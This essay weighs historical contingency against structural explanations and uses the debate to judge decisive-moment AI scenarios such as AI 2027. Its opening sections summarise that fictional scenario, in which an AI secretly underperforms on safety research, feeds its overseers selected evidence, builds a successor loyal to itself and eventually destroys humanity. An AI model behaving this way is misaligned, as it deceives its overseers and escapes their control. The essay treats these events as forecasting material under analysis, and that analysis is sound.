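# Contingency and turning points in history, and what they imply for AI scenarios that hinge on one decision

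## What a decisive-moment AI story claims about history

An outcome is historically contingent if it depended on events that could easily have gone otherwise. Historians, philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about how much of the past was contingent and how much followed from slow-moving conditions that no single person could have changed. The disagreement also matters for forecasts. Some widely read scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) have a decisive-moment plot, in which a few people make one choice within a short time and that choice settles the long-run outcome. Anyone who finds such a plot credible is relying on a view of how history works.

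*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a prominent example of a decisive-moment AI story. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The scenario's outcome depends on a committee vote.

### The vote and its two endings

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival, is two months behind. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals other than those its developers specified. The evidence is indirect. When an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research tasks, as they would if they had been underperforming on purpose.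 Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect topics such as deception and takeover during unrelated work.

OpenBrain's safety researchers circulate a memo on these findings, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on a system nobody can vouch for, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. As a compromise,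 the chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings from this point. The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two members switching their votes would reverse either result.

After the vote to continue, a few quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 soon controls what evidence reaches the committee. In November, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the President turns down the offer. According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably, in retrospect, the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Over the next two years, the AI systems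 spread through government, the armed forces and industry. In 2029, the American and Chinese systems arrange for a joint successor to replace them, and both governments take this arrangement for a peace settlement. In mid-2030, the joint successor wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain disables the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies, collect contradictory answers, and obtain enough proof for the company to shut the model down. Its replacement is less capable but reasons in readable English. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so the President uses emergency powers to give it its American competitors' computing resources, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 per cent. By April 2028 the company has built a superintelligence.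 Some of its safety researchers beg for more time to check the system and do not get it, but the system turns out to be aligned. A treaty with China follows in July 2028. By 2030 a bloodless coup has brought elections to China, countries are joining a world government under American control, and people are starting to settle the solar system.

In the web edition of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues caution that they wrote the race ending first, as the course that seemed most plausible to them, and that they explored many other branches. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. The scenario's timeline has held up better than many readers expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November 2026 that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial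 deliberate slowdown.

### Five claims inside the plot

For a plot like this to describe the real future, five things have to be true.

1. A short window will occur in which the outcome is still open.
2. One small body will hold the choice during that window.
3. What the body chooses will change the outcome.
4. The effect of the choice will last.
5. A writer can identify the moment beforehand.

The window in *AI 2027* is narrow, opening when the evidence against Agent-4 comes to light in September 2027 and closing around the end of December. Writers can drop the claim that one small body holds the choice and keep the rest. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same project, OpenBrain has two strong competitors only one month behind it, so a vote at OpenBrain no longer decides for everyone. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues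 (2026) place the choice with two governments, the United States and China, which take decisive action and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They offer that story as a recommendation, so they are not committed to predicting that anyone will act.

The claim that a choice changes the outcome can be stronger or weaker, depending on the probability jump, which is how much the choice changes the chance of that outcome. Suppose that human extinction had a 60 per cent chance after a vote to continue and a 50 per cent chance after a vote to slow down. The jump would be ten percentage points. That would be ample reason to care about the vote, but the vote would be far from settling whether humanity survived. A story with two endings, one fatal and one happy, can easily suggest a jump close to 100 points, because each branch shows only one of the many ways events could go after the vote.

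A decision can change the next five years but have little effect on the next fifty. In the race ending, the effect is permanent because nobody survives to reverse it, and in the slowdown ending it lasts because a superintelligence enforces the arrangements that follow.

The claim about foresight concerns what the writer knows. All the other claims could be true of some meeting in the coming years even if no one can now say which meeting it will be or who will attend. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the foresight claim only weakly. They present their story as one of many possible futures, and compare predicting the strategy of Agent-4 and its successors to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player.

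A historian can accept some of these claims and reject others. One historian of the First World War, for example, may hold that a few ministers and monarchs had a real choice in July 1914 and that a different choice would have kept the peace that summer, but still believe that the rivalry between the powers would have produced a similar war within a few years. That historian accepts the claims about the window, the small body and the immediate effect, but rejects the claim of a lasting effect. Another may think the effect was lasting but deny that anyone in early June could have identified the month ahead as the dangerous one. Because the probabilities multiply, a reader who gives each claim a four-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a one-in-three chance.

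### Contingency, structure, turning point, counterfactual

Four terms recur in the historians' debates, and two familiar episodes are enough to illustrate them.

The killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914 is a standard example of contingency. He could have survived, as other targets of assassination attempts have. The statement that the First World War might not have happened if he had survived is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past event had been different. Nobody can observe that alternative history, so support for the claim has to come from what we know about the causes at work in actual history.

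A turning point is a short period after which a process runs in a lastingly different direction. Historians commonly treat Julius Caesar's crossing of the river Rubicon in 49 BC as one, since it began the civil war that led from the Roman Republic to the rule of emperors. Structure is the set of slow-moving conditions, such as technology, resources, institutions and incentives, that limit what individuals can change. Caesar could decide whether to cross the Rubicon, but he could not have checked a watch as he did so. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, a thesis on how historians explain science, uses the watch to distinguish historical limits from physical ones, since Caesar lacked a watch because of when and where he lived, not because of any law of nature.

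### Chance and sensitivity

*Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* collects definitions of contingency based on chance, uniqueness, unpredictability or free human agency. For a story about a committee vote, the most important distinction is between contingency as chance and as sensitivity to earlier conditions.

In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty (2006) distinguishes two meanings of contingency in the work of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again. The first is that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. If survival in the great extinction of Cambrian animals was something like a lottery, a second run from identical conditions might leave different survivors, and perhaps no vertebrates. The second is that different starting points lead to different outcomes,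 even under similar pressures. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have the remnants of a pelvis. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, whose position doesn't show where inside the rim it started.

Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, defines contingency solely by sensitivity to initial conditions. An outcome is more contingent the more it depends on them, and more necessary the less it does. Contingency is then a matter of degree and distinct from chance. The definition also avoids the problem of free will, so one can ask how much depended on a vote without deciding whether the voters could have chosen differently in some deeper sense.

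A process with no chance in it can still be contingent. One example is a rule that doubles a number at every step and drops whatever stands before the decimal point. After nine steps, 0.100 becomes 0.200 and 0.101 becomes 0.712, so a gap of one thousandth has grown 512-fold. The rule is deterministic, and anyone who repeats the calculation from 0.100 will get 0.200, but an observer who knows the starting number only to two decimal places cannot say where it will end up. A rule that halves the number at every step is just as deterministic but behaves like the bowl, because after nine steps the same gap has shrunk to about two millionths.

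Chance, where an earlier state does not fix the later one, can also occur without sensitivity, where neighbouring histories drift apart. Bouterse points out that histories can part by chance and later converge, as when a company settles a disputed policy by drawing lots and market pressure pushes it to the other policy a year later.

In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty objects that sensitivity alone doesn't explain where the small initial difference comes from. In a deterministic world the past could only have led to what did happen, so imagining a slightly different start requires supposing a minor miracle. If chance is real, the same starting point can lead to different events and no miracle is needed. Bouterse avoids the problem another way, by arguing that historians' descriptions are always incomplete. "Someone tried to kill the archduke" fits many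 slightly different states of the world, and in some of them the archduke lives. On this account, an alternative is historically possible if nothing in the description rules it out. Bouterse's version is enough for scenarios about the future, since a forecaster knows even less about a future committee than a historian knows about Sarajevo.

*AI 2027* depends on contingency in both senses. The first claim is that the situation in October 2027, with its leaked memo, frightened officials and close rival, does not settle how the committee will vote. This is easy to grant, and it does not require the vote to be random or inexplicable. In the slowdown ending, the members have good reasons for their choice, namely public pressure and their own fear of misalignment. The harder claim is that events after the vote behave like the doubling rule rather than the marble. If competition with China, commercial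 pressure and the difficulty of the technical problem would have pulled both branches towards a similar end, then the vote decided very little, even if it could have gone either way.

Historians and social scientists disagree about how much a single decision can change history. Some hold that single choices and accidents do redirect it, and that a small change at the right moment can alter everything that follows. Others give most of the weight to structure, drawing on what the encyclopedia entry *Determinism in History* describes as the limited extent to which individuals and groups seem able to shape events to their purposes. Some theorists of historical writing argue that turning points are made afterwards, when someone arranges events into a story. Many political scientists and economic historians think choices matter a great deal in short periods, which they call critical junctures,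 and much less once the results have locked in. Some writers on AI expect advanced AI to break with past patterns, which would make the historical record a poor guide to how much one decision could do.

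## The case that single choices and accidents redirect history

Some historians and philosophers hold that particular people, and sometimes plain accidents, have changed the course of history. The best-known early statement of this view is *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History* (1841), a collection of lectures by the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle. Carlyle held that world history was essentially the biography of great men, including prophets, poets and men of letters as well as rulers. He did little to show that events would have gone differently without them. Later defenders dropped the hero-worship but kept the idea that it matters who is involved.

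### From great men to forks in the road

In *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), the American philosopher and psychologist William James answered Herbert Spencer, who held that a great man is a product of his society, and that the real explanation of the changes he makes must lie in the conditions that produced him. James drew an analogy from Darwin, who had separated the causes that produce a variation from the causes that preserve it. Tall trees explain why a long-necked giraffe survives, but not why it was born with a long neck. Similarly, James argued, a society's circumstances largely determine whether a gifted person gets a hearing, but the gifts come from physiological causes unrelated to the state of society. If Shakespeare had died in infancy, no other mother in Stratford would have had to produce a copy of him.

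Once a society takes up such a person, the person changes it. James compared the process to fermentation, where what becomes of a jar of milk depends on which ferment gets in first. His political example was Robert Clive, who tried to shoot himself as a young man in Madras and went on to win much of India for Britain. James doubted that England would have had its imperial ambitions if Clive had killed himself. He also called war "a true point of bifurcation", and held that each such fork permanently rules out some later ones.

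James thought individuals could redirect history only when circumstances allowed it. Cromwell and Napoleon needed their revolutions, and James Watt could have done nothing in a tribe that had not learned to smelt iron. In James's account of Italian and German unification, circumstances made the broad outcome likely and individuals settled its form. He thought an observer could have confidently predicted that both countries would unite if somebody started the process, but not that each would do so under one dominant state instead of as a federation. That depended on Napoleon III, Bismarck and Cavour holding power at the same time.

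James did not test the claim about Clive, and another East India Company officer might have done much the same. His reply to Spencer is also less damaging than it looks. James wrote that if a boy kills a sparrow with a stone, it would be foolish to blame the Milky Way, although a different universe might have had no such boy in it. That is good advice about where to look for a cause. But if ten boys had been throwing stones at the same bird, removing one would have made little difference, and Spencer could say that history is usually like that.

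In *The Hero in History* (1943), the philosopher Sidney Hook tried to say when removing one person would matter by distinguishing eventful people from event-making ones. An eventful person happens to hold a position in which any choice will have large consequences. An event-making person has a large effect because of unusual intelligence, will or character, and helps to create the alternatives as well as choosing between them. A review of the book in The Spectator (1945) gave the Roman emperor Constantine as an example of an eventful person. His conversion to Christianity had great consequences, but the reviewer saw no heroic stature in him and thought he had promoted the religion for imperial reasons.

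Hook's test case was Russia in 1917. He judged that the February revolution, which ended the monarchy, was inevitable, but that the October revolution depended on Lenin. When Lenin returned from exile in April, leading Bolsheviks in Petrograd were giving the new government conditional support, and he spent months pressing the party to seize power. On 10 October, by the old Russian calendar, its Central Committee voted 10–2 for an armed rising. An account that began with that vote would leave out most of what Lenin did to bring it about. The committee members in *AI 2027* matter because of the seats they hold, which makes them eventful in Hook's sense. The researchers who write the memo and the whistleblower who leaks it come closer to making the event, because without them there would have been no vote.

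### Berlin on inevitability

Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, attacked on moral grounds the view that impersonal forces make every decision inevitable. He published his lecture *Historical Inevitability* in 1954. According to a bibliography at Wolfson College, Oxford, he had delivered it as "History as an Alibi". Berlin argued that when we blame Napoleon for a policy, we assume that he could have chosen another. If his decision was inevitable, he could not have, and blaming him makes no more sense than blaming a puppet. Berlin thought that nobody could consistently live or write history by this view, including the historians who claimed to. He concluded that they should stop writing as though inevitability were an established fact.

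Many philosophers reject the first step, holding that people can deserve blame for acting on their own reasons, without coercion, even if earlier causes fixed those reasons. Determinism could also be true however badly it fits our habits of praise and blame. Berlin's argument is also hard to use as evidence that choices redirect history, because a deterministic process can be highly sensitive to small changes, as the doubling rule was, and people with perfect freedom can make choices that have no lasting effect. The argument gives historians a reason to ask what options people had, but no way to find out how much depended on the option they took.

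Contingent events still have causes. *Explaining large historical change*, an essay on the philosophy of history, describes large events as the result of several strands of causation meeting, each of which could have gone differently. Historians can still study the mechanisms in each strand. The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff has done this for a vote much like the one in *AI 2027*, in which a small number of people decide under pressure and without knowing what their colleagues will do.

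### Assemblies that gave up their power

Ermakoff's *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008) examines two parliaments that voted to hand their powers to one man. The first vote took place in Berlin on 23 March 1933. Hitler, chancellor since January, wanted an Enabling Act that would let his government make laws and alter the constitution for four years without parliament. The bill needed two thirds of the votes in the Reichstag. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, he was still 31 votes short after eliminating the Communist deputies, and he won over the Catholic Centre Party. The bill passed by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against it.

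On 10 July 1940, a few weeks after Germany defeated France, the French parliament met in the casino at Vichy and gave Marshal Philippe Pétain full power to write a new constitution. The vote ended the Third Republic. Chemins de mémoire's *10 July 1940*, a French government page, gives the result as 570 in favour and 80 against, with 20 abstentions, though other counts have 569 in favour. The Académie de Clermont-Ferrand counts 177 absent members, including soldiers still in uniform, Communists who had lost their seats, and politicians who had sailed to Morocco.

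In *Abdication and political collapse*, a later article in Politika, Ermakoff examines three common explanations for why a parliament would do this. He tests them mainly on the German vote.

One explanation is coercion. Nazi activists had attacked opponents throughout the election campaign, and on the day of the vote a crowd outside the hall threatened trouble if the bill failed. A president of the French parliament's lower house explained the Vichy vote in a similar way. In the Assemblée nationale's *Discours Vichy Hommage 80 parlementaires*, a speech honouring the members who voted no, he said that Pierre Laval, who steered the vote, and his men put almost physical pressure on the members. Ermakoff does not deny the violence. But the Social Democrats were in more danger than the Centre Party, and every one of them who could attend voted no, even though some thought that abstaining might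 secure a tolerable future.

Another explanation is that the deputies misjudged Hitler. Oskar Farny, a Centre Party deputy, said so after the war, when he had to answer a questionnaire about his conduct under the Nazis. The record from early 1933 contradicts him. Ludwig Kaas, the party's chairman, had warned of a Nazi dictatorship in a party bulletin in February, and a confidential memo of early March reported rumours that the Nazis would eliminate the party. Hitler had told a court in 1930 that he intended to overthrow the republic by legal means. Ermakoff suggests that people who had voted yes came up with this explanation afterwards, when they needed a reason for their vote.

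Centre Party deputies agonised over the bill, which they would not have done if they had welcomed the result. This contradicts the remaining explanation, collusion, which holds that the party had little attachment to democracy and was content to see it go. At a party meeting on the morning of the vote, Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, called the bill the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament. Three other deputies, Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth, spoke against it in the afternoon. The whole party then voted for it.

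Ermakoff's own explanation starts from Kaas's argument at the party's meeting that day that nobody could bear the responsibility of voting alone, so the vote had to be "depersonalized". Some deputies had firm views and would have acted on them regardless, but most were unsure, afraid of standing out, and waiting to see what the others would do. A group in that state has no settled intention to discover, because each person's choice depends on everyone else's. Agreement can then form in three ways.

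- A few members commit themselves in public, some waiting members follow, and their example brings in others. Ermakoff calls this sequential alignment.
- Members sound one another out in private and form an expectation of where the group is heading.
- Members all learn of the same public event and guess how the others will react to it, without discussing it. Ermakoff calls this tacit alignment.

For the sequential case, Ermakoff draws on a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. If a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all hundred have joined. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person acts and nobody follows. The two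 crowds are so similar that a survey of their opinions would hardly distinguish them.

The coercion account and Ermakoff's are less opposed than he sometimes makes them sound, since fear is a large part of why deputies wanted to hide in a crowd. Alignment also explains why frightened people in similar positions acted together, and why one party held firm while another gave way. The German vote, too, depended on groups acting together. If the Centre Party, with 73 seats, had been the only one to switch to no, the bill would still have had 371 of the 538 votes cast, or 69 per cent, which was just enough to pass. Its refusal would have stopped the bill only if some of the smaller parties had followed.

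### The night of 4 August 1789

The third case is happier and shows the signal more clearly. Peasants across France had spent July attacking castles and burning the records of what they owed their lords. On the evening of 4 August, the National Assembly met at Versailles to discuss a decree for restoring order. The vicomte de Noailles instead proposed abolishing feudal rights and letting peasants buy out their dues, and the duc d'Aiguillon seconded him. Speakers from the Third Estate, which represented commoners, then denounced feudal abuses. This angered the nobles, and the evening could have ended in a quarrel.

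Then the duc du Châtelet stood up, supported the motion and gave up his own feudal rights on the spot. Other nobles followed, clergy renounced their tithes, and deputies gave up the privileges of towns and provinces. The comte de Lally-Tollendal passed the chair a note asking him to close the session because nobody was in control of himself. By about half past two in the morning, the deputies had dismantled the legal basis of a society of ranks.

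Later writers, among them Gustave Le Bon and Émile Durkheim, attributed the night's events to collective emotion. Ermakoff's timeline in the Politika article counts against this. The nobles hesitated before du Châtelet's declaration, and the joy came after it. In his reading, the turn came when someone made a public statement to a group of people who did not know what to do.

Elster (2007), in *The night of August 4, 1789*, calls the peasant risings a far more important trigger than that morning's debate on the rights of man. The risings threatened the estates of the nobles, who were themselves safe at Versailles. *The two great fears of 1789* presents that summer as the beginning of a civil war that the elite averted, or postponed, by making concessions. A group of reforming deputies had also planned something like Noailles's motion the night before. Some concession to the peasants was therefore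 likely that month, whoever spoke. The hesitation and the signal explain how a plan to let peasants buy out their dues grew in six hours into a general surrender of privilege.

### What alignment means for a committee vote

Ermakoff's work supports one part of the plot of *AI 2027* very well. If the members of an oversight committee are frightened and unsure of one another, even someone who knew all their private opinions could not predict how they would vote. Suppose that two of ten members will vote to stop using Agent-4 whatever happens, two will vote to continue, and six want to be with the majority. They vote aloud in turn. If a firm opponent of Agent-4 goes first and the six come next, the committee votes 8–2 to stop. If a firm supporter goes first instead, it votes 8–2 to continue, even though every member's beliefs are the same in both cases.

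The voting procedure therefore matters as much as the people. Elster notes that when deputies vote by roll call in alphabetical order, an influential member whose name begins with A can change the result. For this reason, Jeremy Bentham advised the French in 1789 to make votes as close to simultaneous as possible. A secret ballot prevents members from following earlier votes, although they can still guess one another's intentions beforehand. A scenario omits details Ermakoff would examine if it doesn't specify who spoke first and whether the others could see how that person voted.

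His cases also make the 6–4 split look odd. When members align with one another, the results tend to be lopsided, such as 444–94, 570–80 and the unanimous vote that ended the night of 4 August. A narrow split suggests that members are voting on their own convictions. If so, much of the outcome was settled when somebody chose the members, and the month of the vote is less of a turning point than the story suggests.

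None of this shows that the vote changes what happens afterwards. By March 1933, Hitler's government already had emergency powers to arrest its opponents, and in July 1940 the German army occupied more than half of France. Refusals would have deprived both regimes of their claim to legality, but it is hard to say how much else they would have changed. *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2016), a response to Ermakoff, describes such votes as closing off any path back to constitutional rule. The legal path did close, but constitutional government returned to France within about five years and to West Germany in 1949, after Allied armies had defeated Germany. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody is left to reverse the outcome as the Allies did.

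### Whether Britain had to abolish slavery

The abolition of slavery is a harder test, because its effects have lasted for generations and spread across the world. Britain was one of the largest slave-trading nations when it banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 Parliament passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. Historians still disagree about whether abolition was likely.

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation for British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped finance British industry, but that the Caribbean sugar colonies declined after American independence, and manufacturers who wanted free trade no longer had reason to protect the planters' privileged market. Williams accepted that the campaigners played a part but thought earlier historians had greatly exaggerated it. If he was right, a different set of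 campaigners would have changed the date of abolition by a few years at most.

Seymour Drescher disputed the factual basis of Williams's argument in *Econocide* (1977). He argued that the slave colonies were still thriving, and still important to British trade, when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, so Britain acted against its own economic interest. The cost of emancipation also supports his view. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. Defenders of Williams have replied with evidence that planters faced a glut of sugar and falling profits in the years just before the ban.

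Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), asked why a British campaign against the slave trade formed at all, since plenty of people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. He credits the American Revolution. Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy over slavery, and defeat left many in Britain anxious about the moral standing of their empire. Opposing the slave trade became a way to earn credit, the "moral capital" of the title. Small networks of Quakers and Evangelicals were ready to act on this, and in 1787 twelve men founded the committee that ran the national campaign. Had the colonies stayed in the empire, American and Caribbean slaveholders would have formed a much stronger bloc against the campaign.

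The philosopher William MacAskill drew on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable, and that a world as rich as ours could have kept slavery on a large scale. Britain used treaties, money and warships to push many other countries to abolish slavery, so the fact that nearly every country has abolished it doesn't show that each would have done so independently. MacAskill's broader point was that moral progress is not automatic. If some technology, such as advanced AI, one day lets a society make its values permanent, its future will depend a good deal on which values it holds at the time.

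Drescher's evidence seriously weakens the claim that economic decline made abolition inevitable. But other slow-moving conditions, such as a free press and a parliament open to petitions, also favoured the campaign, so abolition was not necessarily a fluke. Enslaved people put pressure on the system too, most dramatically in the revolution in Haiti and the Jamaican rising of 1831. The contingency Brown describes lies in a war and a set of friendships over some twenty years, not in one decision. The parliamentary votes look much less decisive. In 1796, the House of Commons rejected a bill to end the slave trade by 74 votes to 70, with several supporters reportedly away at the opera. Five more votes in favour would have carried it that night, though the House of Lords could still have blocked it. Eleven years later, the Commons backed abolition by 283 to 16.

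## The case that structures set the outcome

The House of Commons rejected a ban on the slave trade in 1796 and passed one eleven years later. Writers who give most weight to structure think one vote can usually do little more than cause a delay like this. In their view, conditions create roles and people fill them, and if one person doesn't do what the conditions favour, someone else soon will. Most accept that individuals can change the timing and details of events, but not their direction.

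### What structural historians leave to individuals

Herbert Spencer, the British social theorist whom James was answering, attacked Carlyle's view of great men in *The Study of Sociology* (1873). Spencer argued that unless God sends great men, their society has to make them before they can remake it. He compared the great man to the grain of powder that sets off a cannon, and thought it foolish to credit that grain with sinking a ship while ignoring the main charge, the shell and the gun. Likewise, the Prussian general Moltke could not have won his campaigns without a nation of some forty million people to supply strong and obedient soldiers.

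Spencer made an exception for early societies that did little but fight one another, where he thought a capable leader could be all-important. He believed that in larger and more peaceful societies, new institutions and habits appear without any ruler planning them. In his view, a leader can still set off a change there, but its main causes lie in earlier generations.

Part of Spencer's argument relied on false racial claims about inherited ability. The rest shows only that no great man could have succeeded alone, which James accepted. Spencer still needed a reason to think another general would have won the same wars if Moltke had died young.

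In the second epilogue to *War and Peace* (1869), Leo Tolstoy denied that leaders' commands cause events at all. His example was Napoleon, who spent years giving orders for an invasion of England that never happened, and then invaded Russia, a country he had often said he wanted as an ally. Tolstoy argued that leaders give countless orders, most of which come to nothing, and that historians remember the few that match what large numbers of people went on to do. He compared this to a group of men hauling a log, each with an opinion about where it should go. The log ends up where one of them suggested, and afterwards that man seems to have given the order. Tolstoy also thought our feeling of acting freely was misleading, like our feeling that the earth stands still.

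The point about forgotten orders is a good reason not to judge a decision's importance by what came after it. But French conscripts had no reason of their own to walk to Moscow and would hardly have gone there together without a command. An order can get people to do the same thing when they would otherwise have done different things, much as du Châtelet's declaration did on the night of 4 August 1789.

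The French historian Fernand Braudel gave the structural view its best-known form in *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1949). He distinguished three speeds of historical time. Geography and climate change so slowly that they seem to stand still. Economies, populations and states change over decades or generations. Events such as battles, treaties and the decisions of kings pass fastest, and Braudel compared them to foam on the waves.

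One of Braudel's cases was Don John of Austria, who commanded the Christian fleet that defeated the Ottomans at Lepanto in 1571. Braudel described the freedom of such a man as "a tiny island, almost a prison", in a passage quoted by the American sociologist Randall Collins (2004) in *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*. For Braudel, a successful leader recognises the constraints and pushes in the direction things are already going. The aftermath of Lepanto largely fits this view. The Ottomans built a new fleet within a year, and in 1573 Venice gave up Cyprus, the island over which the war had started.

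However, a fast event can have lasting effects. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within about five years, and the population took more than a century to recover. Braudel's scheme sorts events by how quickly they happen, which does not predict how long their effects will last.

In *What Is History?* (1961), E. H. Carr, a British historian of Soviet Russia, imagined a man named Jones who drives home from a party after drinking too much, in a car with bad brakes, and at a blind corner kills Robinson, who was crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Robinson would be alive if he had not been a smoker. Yet an inquiry would blame the drink, the brakes or the corner rather than the smoking, because drunk driving, bad brakes and blind corners cause other deaths too, and addressing them would prevent some.

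Carr applied this to accidents in history, such as Lenin's early death in 1924. He accepted that they had changed the course of events, in direction as well as detail, but argued that historians should leave them out of their explanations because they teach us nothing general. That is sensible advice for someone looking for lessons, though people affected by an accident, such as Robinson's family, would still have good reason to care about its particular causes. The advice also gives no reason to think that a particular vote could not have lasting effects.

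### Substitution

In an 1898 essay on the role of the individual in history, the early Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov supplied the argument that Spencer lacked. During the Seven Years' War, Louis XV's mistress, Madame de Pompadour, protected an incompetent general named Soubise, and France lost the war and its best colonies. Plekhanov conceded that personal weakness at court had made defeat more likely. But he argued that it could do so only because French society had no means of overruling the king, and that a weakness for women in the king's cook would have had no historical importance.

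Plekhanov then argued that if a bullet had killed Napoleon at the Battle of Arcole in 1796, another general would have taken his place. By 1799, the French middle classes wanted a general to restore order, and the politician Sieyès was looking for a suitable "sword". His first choice, Joubert (Plekhanov wrote Jourdan by mistake), had died in battle, and several other names came up before Napoleon's. France had plenty of ambitious generals, because the revolution had opened high command to men whom the old order would have kept out. In 1789, the future marshals Lannes and Bessières were a dyer and a barber. Plekhanov called Napoleon's seeming irreplaceable an optical illusion, which arose because once he had the post, none of his rivals could show what they would have done with it.

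Plekhanov concluded that influential people can change individual features of events, even very large ones, but not their general trend. A more peaceful general in Napoleon's place, he wrote, might not have turned all of Europe against France. In that case the Bourbon kings would never have returned, and the liberal monarchy of 1830 might have arrived in 1820 or 1825. The Napoleonic Wars killed several million people, but Plekhanov could treat them as a detail because he was asking which class would end up ruling France. Someone asking how many Europeans would die in the next fifteen years could accept all his facts and conclude that Napoleon mattered enormously.

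Substitution is the core of the structural case. It depends on four conditions.

- Several people or groups want the result and are able to bring it about.
- If one of them fails or refuses, the reward is still there for the others.
- Someone else acts before conditions change.
- What the substitute does has much the same effect.

One group's decision to quit affects the outcome less when more groups could take its place. Suppose that ten groups are trying to build something and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of succeeding within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If one group drops out, the chance falls by about one percentage point, to about 96 per cent. With only two groups, the chance is 51 per cent, and it falls by 21 points, to 30 per cent, if one drops out.

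This calculation assumes that the groups act independently. If they watch each other closely, as the deputies did in the parliaments Ermakoff studied, one group's refusal might persuade others to refuse, and its effect could be much larger. The effect could also be smaller if a rival sees a chance to win and works harder.

Collins applies the same reasoning to whole states. He thinks empires decline the way a tree loses its leaves. If one windstorm does not blow them off, a later one will, so the amount of stormy weather matters more than any single gust. An army fighting far from home becomes expensive and eventually loses somewhere, so he doubts that a Roman victory over the Germans in AD 9 would have kept the empire growing. He estimates from a survey of changes in political boundaries that a single event can divert the larger pattern for 30 to 50 years. By that estimate, a German victory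 over Britain in 1940 would have shaped the next four decades or so before history moved back towards the course we know.

As evidence, Collins points out that in 1980 he predicted the Soviet empire would collapse within 30 to 50 years, and it collapsed in eleven. The prediction was right when many experts expected the Soviet Union to last, but one success is not much of a test. A window that wide is also easier to get right than a date, and forty years is half a lifetime or more for the people living through it.

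### Evidence from simultaneous invention

Substitution is easiest to study in science and technology, where records often show who else was working on a problem. In 1922, the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus, developed by both Newton and Leibniz, oxygen, discovered by both Scheele and Priestley, and sunspots, which four astronomers observed in or around 1611. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a society has the necessary knowledge and tools, an invention becomes very likely, whoever happens to be alive.

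Their fellow sociologist Robert K. Merton went further in 1961, proposing in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those with only one known discoverer. One of his more plausible arguments, as the historian John Hedley Brooke describes it, is that scientists worry a great deal about being first, as they would if they knew that others were close behind. When someone does publish first, the others stop, and the record shows a single discoverer. The work of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, offers a rough test. He left many results unpublished, so nobody else had a reason to stop, and other scientists later made the same discoveries.

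Some cases of independent discovery are hard to dispute. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers, at a time when Japan had very little contact with Europe. Their results appeared in posthumous books, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713.

The evidence is weaker, though, than the length of the list suggests. Ogburn and Thomas collected their cases from histories of science, which pay close attention to quarrels over who was first. They did not count the inventions that only one person made, so the list cannot show what share of all inventions someone else would have made anyway. And if every discovery made by only one person counts as a multiple that somebody cut short, it is hard to say what evidence could count against the theory.

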